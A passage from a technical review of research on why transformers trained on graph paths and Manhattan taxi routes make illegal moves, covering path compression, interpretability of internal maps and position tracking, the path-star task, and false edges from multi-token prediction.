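When a model trains on the path V, M, S, U, it learns to predict U from a context that contains the current node S, but also M and V. It can therefore learn, correctly, both that U comes directly after S and that U often comes three steps after V. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model does not separate these two relations, so when it is at V and should consider only single steps, the three-step association also gives U some probability.

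They write the probability of moving from *x* to *y* as

*P*(*y* | *x*) = λ₁*T*(*x*, *y*) + λ₂*T*²(*x*, *y*) + λ₃*T*³(*x*, *y*) + …

*T*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that a random walker at *x*, choosing uniformly among the outgoing edges, moves to *y*. *T*² and *T*³ are the probabilities of being at *y* after two and three such steps. The λs are the weights the model gives to each distance, and they add up to one. A model with λ₁ = 1 would never make an illegal move.

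In an invented example, V has ten neighbours. Each neighbour has one outgoing edge, to its own second-ring node. Each second-ring node has two outgoing edges, one to U and one to a node that no other route reaches. Half of all three-step walks from V therefore end at U. λ₁ is 0.70, and λ₂ and λ₃ are 0.15 each.

| Next node from V | Number | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours (legal) | 10 | 0.070 | 0.700 |
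| Second-ring nodes | 10 | 0.015 | 0.150 |
| U | 1 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Minor nodes | 10 | 0.0075 | 0.075 |

Legal moves have 70% of the probability, but that is split among ten neighbours, while ten routes converge on U. U is therefore the most probable single node, and greedy decoding would jump to it every time. If the one-step probabilities also follow the training data, and the correct neighbour accounts for only 2% of the departures from V, that neighbour's probability drops to 0.014 and U is more than five times as likely.

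Dai and colleagues prove when such a reversal happens. If only one route leads to a node two steps away, the jump beats the true neighbour only when λ₂ is larger than λ₁ times the number of edges leaving that neighbour, so a single route is rarely enough. False edges should appear where many routes converge or where the nodes in between have few exits, which fits the claim about skipped bridge nodes. The formula doesn't include the out-degree of the landing node. The first author suggests in *Graph for LLM (3)* that nodes with many outgoing edges turn up more often in the training paths.

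The proof starts from the mixture and doesn't show that training produces one. I see two further gaps that matter more.

The formula leaves out the target, although the same appendix shows that the best next step depends on it. If the model's map contains a false edge, the model should jump from V to U even when U doesn't lead to the target. The jump should become rarer when the target changes if the target's influence causes it, as in the additive score of *ALPINE*. The mixture also doesn't explain why accuracy rises and then falls during training. The training paths are the same in every pass, so their frequencies alone can't cause this. Long training would have to shift weight from single steps to longer ones, and the formula doesn't explain why it would.

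The geometric memory that Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe is another possible source of false edges. It forms even in models trained only on single edges, so removing long paths from the training data wouldn't prevent false edges if geometric memory is the cause, but it should if the mixture explanation is right.

Research on factual errors gives this idea some support. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, argue that language models hallucinate when frequent but false associations outweigh true ones. According to *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), the error rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of how much more common the competing knowledge is. Neither result depends on skipped steps, so both support the role of frequency more than the mixture.

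### One pass or many

The decline in the graph experiments comes after much repetition of the training data. Dai and colleagues measure progress in steps of seven full passes over the training set, and it is unclear whether "epoch 49" means 49 passes or 49 such steps. Pretraining for large language models usually involves far less repetition. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports training on 0.89 of a pass, with no document seen twice, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports capping the repetition of even the best web text at seven.

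A few passes over the same text seem to do little harm to language models in general. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass is worth nearly as much as fresh text. Repeated text falls to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes, or about ten when the training budget is large for the model's size. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that each further pass does more damage than the last and that the damage is greater for larger models. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced this damage by about 70%. They set weight decay to 1.0, while Dai and colleagues used 0.1, so some of the decline on the graphs may be avoidable. But both studies measured loss on new text, and the story experiment shows that compression can happen without showing up in the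 loss.

A fact can appear many times in training even if each document appears only once. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that "China" appears 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times in the corpus for OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same series as Olmo 3. A common chain of facts could therefore be repeated many times in one pass through the corpus.

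But Chan and colleagues found the opposite order. They asked models to make comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. Small models first chose the country they had seen more often, a tendency that peaked at about 200 training steps and had faded by 1,000. With enough examples of the task, they later learned to compare the areas. The phases came in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every task showed every phase. The preference for common names never quite disappeared. Comparing two countries is a different task from following a route, but the result is a reason not to assume that errors caused by frequency appear late in training.

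Path compression is more likely in fine-tuning, because developers often make several passes over a small dataset. But *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, when fine-tuning on long worked solutions, more passes over a small dataset gave better accuracy than more data. On the graphs, Dai and colleagues also undid part of the damage with further training, most reliably when they rewarded real edges.

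A direct test would use a graph large enough to supply new paths throughout training. One model would see a new path at every step, while another would train for the same number of updates on a small set of repeated paths. If both began to skip nodes, long training on a fixed map would be enough to cause path compression. If only the second did, repetition would be the cause, and a model that sees each route once would probably not learn to skip nodes.

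## The Manhattan taxi models: an accurate map and illegal turns

Unlike the models in the graph experiments, the taxi models of Vafa and colleagues have to track their own position. Vafa and colleagues concluded from the models' mistakes that none had come close to recovering the street map of Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues then examined the internal workings of the most accurate model and found a nearly complete map. They attribute its illegal turns to errors in tracking its position on that map.

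### Three ways to build a ride

The taxi records show where each passenger got in and out but not the route between. Vafa and colleagues took pickups and dropoffs from early 2014 and constructed the routes themselves. One dataset, which Zhong and colleagues later reused, contains 2.9 million rides, each following the shortest route from pickup to dropoff. For another, Vafa and colleagues added random traffic delays to the streets 50 times and found the shortest route each time, which gave 31 million rides.

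The largest dataset has 91 million random walks and doesn't use the taxi records. Each walk starts at a random intersection and takes a random street at every step, for between 3 and 100 steps. Its endpoint becomes the destination. These routes are very indirect, but they expose the model to legal turns that a sensible driver would avoid.

For each dataset, Vafa and colleagues kept the model that did best on held-out rides. For the shortest-path dataset, this was a 12-layer model with 89 million parameters, and for the other two it was a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion. On new pairs of origin and destination, the shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

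### Compression, distinction and detours

Since next-turn legality was nearly perfect for all three models, Vafa and colleagues designed tests that cover more than the next turn. If two routes of equal length reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The compression test samples 30 continuations from the model after one route. The pair passes only if the model still gives every turn in all 30 continuations a probability above 0.01 when they follow the other route.

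The distinction test compares pairs of routes that end in different places. Some short sequences of turns are legal from one place but not from the other. Recall is the share of these sequences that the model accepts after the route where they are legal and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

The detour test lets the model drive but replaces some of its turns with other legal ones. The replacement is any legal turn in a random detour, and the legal turn that the model ranks lowest in an adversarial detour. After each detour, the destination can still be reached within the 100-move limit. A ride counts as valid if every turn is legal and the ride ends at its destination. The last three columns of the table give the share of rides that are valid when random detours replace 1%, 10% and 75% of the turns.

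| Training rides | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 35% | 20% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 5% | 37% | 24% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

With adversarial detours at 75% of the turns, the random-walk model completed 51% of its rides.

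The shortest-path models' low recall results partly from the definition of recall. Even a perfect shortest-path planner with a perfect map would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, and the test would count those turns as rejected. The detour test is fairer to such a planner because it requires only a valid route.

The shortest-path model still does badly on the detour test. Its test rides average a little under 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of the rides contain at least one. About a third of the rides failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the routes that had one.

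The compression score depends heavily on the threshold of 0.01, the probability a turn needs to count as accepted. At a threshold of 0.0001, the random-walk model scores 79% on compression and at least 97% on both distinction measures. At 0.000001, its compression score is 99%, but recall falls to 11% because the model accepts almost everything. The random-walk model's score of 50% is therefore weaker evidence about its map than it seems.

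### Streets that can't exist

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes imply. They picked 6,400 random pairs of intersections, sampled a ride for each, and used an algorithm to trace the rides over the real streets. When a ride contains an impossible turn, the algorithm adds a false street, with the endpoint that allows as many of the following turns as possible. The map for the random-walk model has streets labelled northwest that run east, and others that would need flyovers. Even with false streets, the algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the rides.

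A model with a perfect map might still produce a messy drawing if it made occasional slips. To test this, Vafa and colleagues relabelled one random turn in some correct rides, so that the share of faulty rides matched the model's. The resulting map looked much closer to the real one than the model's did.

This control only rules out isolated errors, because the rest of a relabelled ride still follows real streets. If the model tracks its location incorrectly, it could keep choosing turns for the wrong part of the city, and the algorithm would have to add several false streets to account for them.

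### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues studied the 1.5-billion-parameter random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's hidden state over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection a feature, meaning a direction in the hidden state. To read the taxi's position, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current hidden state. At layer 18, this method was right on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections.

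The model also uses these features. Beckmann and colleagues took rides that were one turn from the destination, subtracted the feature of the true intersection and added that of another intersection next to the destination that required a different turn. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used the features of random intersections.

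The features also encode which turns are legal. When the researchers ran each intersection's average hidden state through the model's output layer, they recovered the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. To test whether the features encode the streets themselves, they trained linear readouts to predict which intersection each turn leads to. The readouts were right for 89.2% of legal turns at intersections left out of their training. The model's map is imperfect but far more accurate than the drawing suggests.

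The model keeps a running estimate of its position instead of recomputing it from the origin and all the turns since. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the position information stored at earlier tokens cut the accuracy of the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the last six positions restored accuracy to 91.7%.

### A compass for the goal

A separate mechanism chooses among the legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues sorted rides by the direction of the destination from the current intersection and found a plane in the hidden state where the angle gives that direction. They call it the goal compass. When they set the compass to a chosen direction at every move, the taxi drove that way for 12 moves with a median error of about 18 degrees.

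Training on random walks produces a compass, even though a random walker isn't heading anywhere, because the prompt includes the place where the walk ended. Given that endpoint, turns toward it are more likely than turns away from it, so a model that tracks its direction predicts the next turn better.

Removing the compass hardly affects whether the model's moves are legal. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%, but at least 99.5% of the moves were still legal.

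An intersection's feature affects the choice of turn far more than the compass does. Before the softmax, the feature gives the intersection's legal turns a score of about +12 and illegal turns about −4, a gap of 16, which multiplies the odds of a legal turn over an illegal one by nearly nine million. Switching the compass from pointing away from the goal to pointing toward it changes the preference between turns toward the goal and other turns by about 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.

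Beckmann and colleagues measured the two effects in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is very large. An illegal turn toward the goal becomes likely only if something shrinks the gap between legal and illegal moves, as in the additive score of *ALPINE*. In the taxi model, a poor estimate of position can shrink that gap.

### How the position goes wrong

About 90% of the variation among the model's 4,516 intersection features lies in 244 of the hidden state's 1,600 dimensions, so the features overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, whereas unrelated features would be 90 degrees apart.

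Normally the signal for the true intersection is strong enough that this doesn't matter. But when that signal weakens and activity along the other features, which Beckmann and colleagues treat as noise, activates a wrong intersection, the model favours turns that are legal there, so an illegal turn becomes likely. The researchers reproduced the effect by weakening the signal and adding noise in rides where the model had the correct position.

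The paper calls the rides used to reconstruct the maps a stress test, because they connect random pairs of intersections, which are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training rides. The model also takes wandering routes like those in its training data, so it often runs out of moves before it arrives. It reached the goal in 81% of stress rides and made an illegal turn in 8.5%, so illegal turns accounted for fewer than half of the failures.

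Most of the illegal turns happened late in a ride and far from the goal. States with at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 still to go make up 0.1% of states in training rides and 5.4% in stress rides, but they account for 57% of the illegal turns. The position signal is especially weak in these states.

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by the state of the model just before each one. The last column gives the share of the probability on illegal turns that disappeared when they removed the position noise.

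| Type of failure | What happens | Share in stress rides | Share in detour rides | Removed with the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | A wrong intersection with a fairly similar feature is the most active | 25% | 33% | 80% |
| Silent slip | The true intersection is still the most active, but others add support for an illegal turn | 24% | 9% | 90% |
| Full corruption | The most active intersection has little in common with the true one | 29% | 49% | 63% |
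| Give-up slip | A feature that promotes stopping becomes active, and the position is noisy | 16% | 9% | 74% |

In a typical fatal slip, the wrong intersection shares a third of its legal turns with the true one. In full corruption, it typically shares none, and the signal for the true position is weaker still, so rebuilding that signal helps more than removing the noise. A give-up slip happens late in a ride, when the goal is still far away. The model nearly ends the ride but produces an illegal turn instead. Suppressing its tendency to stop barely changed the probability of an illegal turn, so noise is probably the cause here too.

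The researchers chose the cutoff between a fatal slip and full corruption, so the exact shares matter less than the common pattern. Another 6% of the illegal turns were unlucky draws, in which sampling picked an illegal turn even though the model gave such turns a total probability below 0.001. Greedy decoding would have avoided these.

### Mistakes that do no harm

The model gets its position wrong more often than it makes an illegal turn, because many position errors don't affect which turns are legal. Intersections with the same set of legal turns tend to have similar features. The map has 104 such sets, and 91% of the features are closer to the average for their own set than to the average for any other. If the model confuses two intersections that both have streets only to the north and west, its next turn will still be legal. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing.

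It gives the model time to recover. On stress rides, the model misread its position at 1.5% of steps and corrected the error within five moves about two thirds of the time. Recovery relies on the record of earlier positions. In a set of cases where the model always recovered with the full record, it recovered in fewer than half when the researchers kept only the last three positions.

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found similar grouping in a model trained on random walks over small grids. In its last layers, corner nodes clustered by corner, edge nodes clustered by the directions open to them, and central nodes formed a single cluster. Some grouping near the output is expected, because a model has to give similar predictions for nodes in the same group, but in the taxi model the grouping appears well before the output.

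The grouping by legal turns also appears early in training. In a smaller taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues tracked from the start, it formed before the model could reliably tell individual intersections apart, and it later loosened a little. This grouping is an easy way to lower the loss, and the protection against illegal moves may be a side effect.

### Why detours and distant goals are hard

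Beckmann and colleagues ran the adversarial detour test on 10,000 rides, with detours at 75% of the turns. The model stopped at the goal in 63.6% of the rides, made an illegal turn in 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place in 10.7%. The 51% reported by Vafa and colleagues probably comes from about 100 rides, judging by its standard error.

A single forced turn didn't noticeably disturb the position signal. But the lowest-ranked legal turn almost always leads away from the goal, so repeated detours push the taxi into the same late and distant states as in the stress test. They also create routes that are very unlikely in the training data, and the position signal weakens on those too.

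The low compression score has a similar cause. The test is meant to detect a model that treats two routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the model had the right intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

They then kept the routes fixed and moved the destination. The pass rate was 98% of pairs when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away and 17% when it was at least 61 moves away. Longer continuations contain more illegal turns and give the model more chances to fail. Thirty continuations of about 85 moves each contain more than 2,500 turns, and the pair fails if any one of them falls below the threshold.

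If lost position causes these failures, giving the model its true position should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's feature to the hidden state after every move. The share of stress rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, detour success from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 52% to 69%.

The correction prevented about two thirds of the illegal rides in the stress test but only a quarter of the failed rides in the detour test. Some detour rides fail because the model stops in the wrong place, and the added signal doesn't remove the noise. Something other than lost position may also contribute. The evidence that lost position causes the failures is therefore stronger for the stress test than for the detour test.

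### What the training rides teach

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three of Vafa and colleagues' models:

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly in at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections with the exact set of legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Next intersection predicted correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
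| Error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Stress rides without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Adversarial detour rides completed | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

All three models have a working compass, but only the random-walk model has a good map. The amount of training can't explain this, because the noisy-shortest-path model has the same architecture and processed nearly twice as many tokens, counting repeats. But the random-walk data includes three times as many different rides, and it covers the city more evenly because the walks start anywhere. Either difference could have contributed.

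The variety of turns is probably the main reason. For a given destination and intersection, the shortest-path data nearly always show the same next turn, so the model can reach a low loss without learning which other turns are legal. Random walks include all the legal turns. Vafa compares this to the board game Othello in MIT's news article about the study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*. Two computers playing Othello at random make even the bad moves that champions avoid.

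Vafa and colleagues tested two Othello models from earlier research. The one trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, and its share of valid games fell to 66% when 1% of its moves were replaced at random. The one trained on synthetic games scored 98% on compression, and its share of valid games stayed above 95% even when half of its moves were replaced.

The figures may make the shortest-path model's map look worse than it is. Vafa and colleagues used a trained linear readout to recover the taxi's position from the model correctly 91% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues got 92% with a similar method, compared with 54% using averages. But the directions found by the readout worked less well than the averages for changing the taxi's position inside the model. The model contains information about position, but either it makes little use of that information or current methods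 can't isolate the part it uses.

Baumgartner and colleagues also compared training on random walks with training on shortest paths, using 4×4 grids whose nodes had new names in every sequence. Their random-walk model formed a coordinate system by layer 8 of 12. After that layer, erasing all the direction tokens from earlier in the sequence did not hurt its performance. Their shortest-path models relied on those tokens in every layer.

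A shortest-path model trained further with random walks in its prompts did better on new grids but still had that dependence. This suggests that adding varied data late in training may not be enough to build a map. The evidence is limited, though, because the model still had to output only shortest paths.

### What remains of the original conclusion

Vafa and colleagues define whether a model has recovered a map by the sequences it can generate, and by that definition none of their models has. A program that searched a correct street map wouldn't start using nonexistent streets after 60 moves, however unusual the route. An accurate map in a model's hidden state is of little use to someone planning routes if a quarter of the detour rides contain an impossible turn.

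But the reconstructed map combines the random-walk model's good internal map with its errors about position, so it doesn't accurately show what the model has learned. The model already encodes nearly all the streets, so more data about them would help little. More training on long rides to distant goals might help a lot.

Part of the problem was also too little training. Vafa and colleagues trained the random-walk model on a single pass through the data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance was still improving after one pass, so they trained for six. They also used a much narrower network with the same number of layers. When Beckmann and colleagues tested the version trained only on next tokens, 96.7% of its stress rides were free of illegal turns, and it completed 77.5% of the adversarial detour rides.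 It misread its position about a third as often as the larger model, though its internal map was no better. (Training it to predict its next hidden state as well reduced the misreadings further.)

### Goal pull or lost position

For the random-walk model, the evidence mostly favours the explanation that it loses track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues also trained a copy of the narrower model and measured it during training. After 10,000 of 300,000 training steps, it already had the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections, and its compass was almost as accurate as it would get. Yet more than half of its stress rides still contained an illegal turn, compared with only 5% by the end of training. Over the remaining steps, its sets of legal turns and its compass barely changed, but it got much better at tracking its position.

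The goal still affects legality, but less directly than a simple pull toward the destination would. Changing the destination from a nearby intersection to a distant one weakened the position signal in 86.5% of cases, even though the taxi hadn't moved. Changing the destination therefore doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations in this model.

The compass could also influence which illegal turn the model makes. It favours a direction whether or not a street runs that way, and when the position signal is weak, even a small effect from the compass may determine which of two illegal turns the model chooses. The experiment that removed the compass can't rule this out, because nearly all moves in those rides were legal anyway. Beckmann and colleagues don't report how many of the illegal turns led toward the destination, so it isn't known how many were illegal shortcuts.

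The pull of the goal may matter more in the two shortest-path models. Their compasses work nearly as well as the random-walk model's, but they get the exact set of legal turns right at fewer than a quarter of intersections, so they are less able to rule out a nonexistent street that leads in the right direction. More than a quarter of their stress rides contain an illegal turn, but the analysis of the four failure types covers only the random-walk model.

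## What predicting several tokens ahead does to legality

The models discussed so far learned to predict only the next token. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens from the same position, in the hope that it will plan further ahead. In many tests, models trained this way find more routes. They also put slightly more probability on steps that don't exist, because the loss for a later token can reinforce the wrong next step as if it led to that token.

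### The path-star task

Much of the case against next-token training rests on Bachmann and Nagarajan's many-armed puzzle, now known as the path-star task. Its *d* arms are equally long and lead out from the start. The edges come in random order and each graph has new node numbers, so the model can't memorise a map and has to find the route from the prompt.

After training on 200,000 graphs, their models fitted the training data perfectly, but in new graphs they chose the right arm only about once in *d* tries, no better than guessing. But when the researchers placed a model on a randomly chosen arm, it followed the edges to the end almost every time, except in graphs with very many arms. So its wrong answers were legal routes to the wrong node.

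Teacher forcing makes the choice of the first node hard to learn. Once the model predicts the later nodes by looking up edges (the Clever Hans cheat), only the loss on the first node can train it to search, and a nearly correct search doesn't lower that loss. If the search takes *l* lookups and there are *C* possible operations for each, only one of the *C*^*l* combinations gives the right answer.

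Bachmann and Nagarajan found two ways around this. When they reversed the paths, so that the model started from the goal, each node had only one possible predecessor, and even small models solved the task. They also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct earlier tokens with an uninformative placeholder, so the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt. This worked only on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the nodes near the goal first, as if working backward.

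They suspected that next-token prediction would fail in the same way on more complex planning tasks. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes this. Frydenlund's eight-layer transformers failed to learn the original task even on graphs of nine nodes, but small changes made it learnable. Hiding some of the earlier tokens was enough, as was training on arms that branch, mixing arms of different lengths, or asking for a route to any node on an arm instead of only its end.

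Frydenlund argues that each change breaks the search into smaller versions of itself. A model that can trace a target back by two edges has learned part of what it needs to trace one back by four. However, none of the methods worked well with more arms or longer ones. In another test, the model had to begin by writing the first and last node of each arm as a pair. It solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs, although matching the pairs involves no choice between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is piecing an arm together from shuffled edges.

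One of the successful methods is a form of multi-token prediction. At each position, the model has to score the nodes still to come in order, each at least one point above the next, and all of them above the nodes of other arms. At the start node, the second-highest score therefore goes to a node two steps away, which isn't a legal move. Greedy decoding would still choose the legal node, but under sampling, a lead of exactly one point would make it only 2.7 times as likely as the illegal one.

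In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found that next-token training alone can solve the original task if the arms are short enough. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters to name the first node of the correct arm. It succeeded when the arms had three nodes after the start and failed when they had four, and adding layers or attention heads did not change this. Bachmann and Nagarajan count the start in an arm's length, so their five-node arms have four nodes after it, just beyond this limit.

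The small model first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which is enough for a legal move, and only later, if at all, to name the right one, which requires planning. With ten arms, it failed to learn even the first step.

Larger models got only slightly further. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 reached seven with worked examples in the prompt and written reasoning switched off.

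When Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on longer arms than those in training, many of the wrong answers were nodes further along the correct arm. For Qwen2.5-7B, these made up 95% of the errors. Such an answer is an illegal shortcut because no edge joins the start to that node. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model traces the arm back from the goal but doesn't complete all the steps to the start. If so, the error comes from an unfinished search rather than from a lost position or a goal that outweighs a missing edge.

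### The multi-token loss

For a sequence *u*₁, *u*₂, … the multi-token loss is

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ log *p*ₖ(*u*ₙ₊ₖ | *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)

where *k* runs from 1 to *K*, the number of tokens to predict, and *p*ₖ is the model's prediction for *k* steps ahead. With *K* = 1 this is ordinary next-token prediction. Some designs give each distance its own output layer, or head. Others share one head and put a separate transfer layer in front of it for each distance beyond the first.

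In the studies described here, the model still generates one token at a time, using only *p*₁. The other predictors can therefore affect legality only through the layers they share with *p*₁.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared next-token and two-token training on the path-star task, using graphs with two arms of five nodes. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they supplied, while two-token training reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

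They then built a tree in which every node along the path branches, so the model can no longer find the answer by looking up the next edge. Next-token training improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. Multi-token training must therefore do more than prevent the model from copying edges.

Gains varied widely on two other tasks. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to make a target number, accuracy rose from 60% with one token to 65% with seven. On 3-SAT, a logic task where the model has to find true or false values that satisfy a formula, accuracy rose from 10% with one token to 28% with two and 87% with seven.

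To explain the path-star result, Huang and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest version of the task, where each arm runs from the start through one middle node to an end node. The second predictor has to output the end node, which is already in the prompt, so the first layer gets a clear signal to attend to it. The second layer can then identify the node whose edge leads there. In next-token training, the signals for the two layers are entangled, which makes this pattern hard to learn.

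The resulting search follows real edges backward, so in principle the model learns to plan ahead without making more illegal moves. But these graphs' edges are given in the prompt, and when a model has to store them in its weights, the extra training losses can also change what it has learned about which edges exist.

### Gains and losses on a memorised graph

The earlier next-token figures for one-layer models on random 100-node graphs come from *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, which also reports results for two- and three-token prediction on such graphs.

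The table gives the share of valid paths by degree of chaining. The last column covers all test paths, most of which are easy.

| Training | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 92.6% | 86.6% | 63.8% | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Two tokens, separate heads | 92.0% | 85.5% | 66.4% | 36.1% | 88.7% |
| Two tokens, sequential (DeepSeek's design) | 93.7% | 88.8% | 67.8% | 31.9% | 90.9% |
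| Two tokens, with next-token injection | 94.1% | 90.0% | 69.5% | 39.3% | 91.7% |
| Two tokens, with injection and a six-layer transfer layer | 94.6% | 90.1% | 72.6% | 43.8% | 92.1% |
| Three tokens, separate heads | 90.8% | 83.4% | 62.2% | 34.6% | 86.9% |

With separate heads, two-token training does better than one-token training on the hard pairs but slightly worse overall, and three-token training does worse on everything except degree 3. Better transfer layers give more consistent gains. Next-token injection adds the embedding of the true next node to the transfer layer's input during training, so the layer only has to learn which node follows that one, without correcting for a wrong guess about the next node.

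The effect of two-token training also depends on embedding size. On 300-node graphs with embeddings of 120 numbers, two-token training solved 50% of the degree-2 pairs, compared with 56% for one-token training. With embeddings of 320 numbers, two-token training did slightly better, with 57.5% against 55.9%. The paper suggests that the signals for different tokens conflict when the embeddings are too small to represent every node.

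The pattern on Blocksworld was similar. With the largest training set, one-token training reached 78%, two-token training with separate heads reached 76%, and the best version with injection reached 86%. These figures don't separate illegal moves from other failures, but the paper warns that the two-step loss can introduce "spurious adjacency", or high weights for edges that don't exist.

### How a shared future creates a false edge

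Zhong and colleagues demonstrate the problem with five states and two training paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. Their linear model has one table that scores the next state and a second, the transfer table, that turns those scores into scores for the state after that. With one-token training, the first table learns only the steps in the data. Two-token training also raises that table's scores for A → D and B → C, which appear in neither path.

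The earlier example graph has the same pattern, with Goal in place of E, so A → D is the same illegal jump.

The general gradient in *Understanding and Enhancing* shows how this happens. Let *b*(*k*) be the score for state *k* as the next step from A, and let *p*(*k*) be its probability after the softmax. Let *Q*(*k*, *k*′) be the transfer table's entry for a step from *k* to *k*′. The score for reaching *k*′ in two steps from A is

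Σₖ *b*(*k*) *Q*(*k*, *k*′)

and *r*(*k*′) is the corresponding probability. The first training path teaches the model that C comes next after A and E comes after that, so the loss at A is

−log *p*(C) − log *r*(E)

To see what happens to the false step, take the derivative with respect to *b*(D). The one-step term contributes *p*(D), which is always positive. Training moves a score against its derivative, so this term pushes the score for A → D down. The two-step term contributes

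Σ *r*(*k*′) *Q*(D, *k*′) − *Q*(D, E)

where the sum runs over all states *k*′. At first every entry of the transfer table is the same, so this comes to zero. But the path from B teaches the table that D leads to E. Suppose that *Q*(D, E) has risen to some positive number *q* and the other entries in D's row are zero. The whole derivative is then

*p*(D) − *q*(1 − *r*(E))

As long as the second part is larger, the score for A → D rises. For example, if *q* = 2, *r*(E) = 0.7 and *p*(D) = 0.05, the derivative is 0.05 − 0.6 = −0.55, and the false step gets stronger. The two-step loss falls when E becomes more likely two steps after A, and one way to achieve that is to give more weight to any state that leads to E, whether or not A has an edge to that state.

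The formula also shows why the effect stays limited. Once the model predicts E with probability 0.99, the second part shrinks to 0.02. The derivative becomes 0.03, and the one-step loss starts to push the false step down again. In this example, both losses can approach zero together, with all the probability on A → C and C → E. The false edge therefore arises from the course of training, and the best solution doesn't require it.

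On a larger graph, several tokens may come second, but the same reasoning applies. The push from each token disappears once the model predicts that token as often as it occurs in the data. Lasting damage is most likely if training stops early or if the model is too small to fit all the targets at once. That would be consistent with the results for 300-node graphs.

### The general result

Zhong and colleagues extend the argument to hidden states. Take two histories with hidden states *h*₁ and *h*₂. They have different next tokens, *y*₁ and *y*₂, but the same token *k* steps ahead. Let *z* be the score that the model gives to *y*₁ after the second history, where *y*₁ isn't the correct next token. The theorem states that training on the *k*-step loss for the first history raises *z*. While that loss *L* updates the weights, *z* changes at the rate

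d*z*/d*t* = −η (∇₂*z*)ᵀ *K*(*h*₂, *h*₁) ∇₁*L*

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to *h*₁ and *h*₂. The neural tangent kernel *K* is a matrix that measures how much a weight change that moves one hidden state also moves the other. By the theorem, the rate is positive, which means that training on the distant token after one history makes that history's next step more likely after the other, whether or not the step is legal there.

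One of the proof's two assumptions is that training stays in the "lazy" regime, where the weights move so little from their starting values that hidden states change almost linearly with them and *K* stays roughly constant. The paper acknowledges that real transformers eventually leave this regime, and it uses the analysis as a guide to which way the loss pushes at a given moment.

The proof relies more heavily on the other assumption, structural alignment, which lets it replace ∇₂*z* with −α∇₂*L*, where α is positive. Any change to *h*₂ that lowers the distant-token loss then also raises the score for *y*₁. The two minus signs cancel, and the rate is positive as long as *K* links the two gradients in the same direction. This is very close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem explains how coupling would work, but experiments are needed to show that it occurs in a trained transformer.

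A model should merge some histories. If two taxi routes end at the same intersection with the same destination, the model should treat them alike. Teoh and colleagues use "belief state" to mean a summary of the past that contains everything needed to predict the future. Two histories can safely share a belief state only if the same predictions about the whole future, including the next step, follow from both. Histories that share a later token but require different next steps don't meet that condition.

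Measurements of hidden states suggest that multi-token training merges such histories. On random graphs, Zhong and colleagues compared states that had the same token two steps ahead but different next tokens. The average cosine similarity between these states was 0.05 after one-token training and 0.23 after two-token training.

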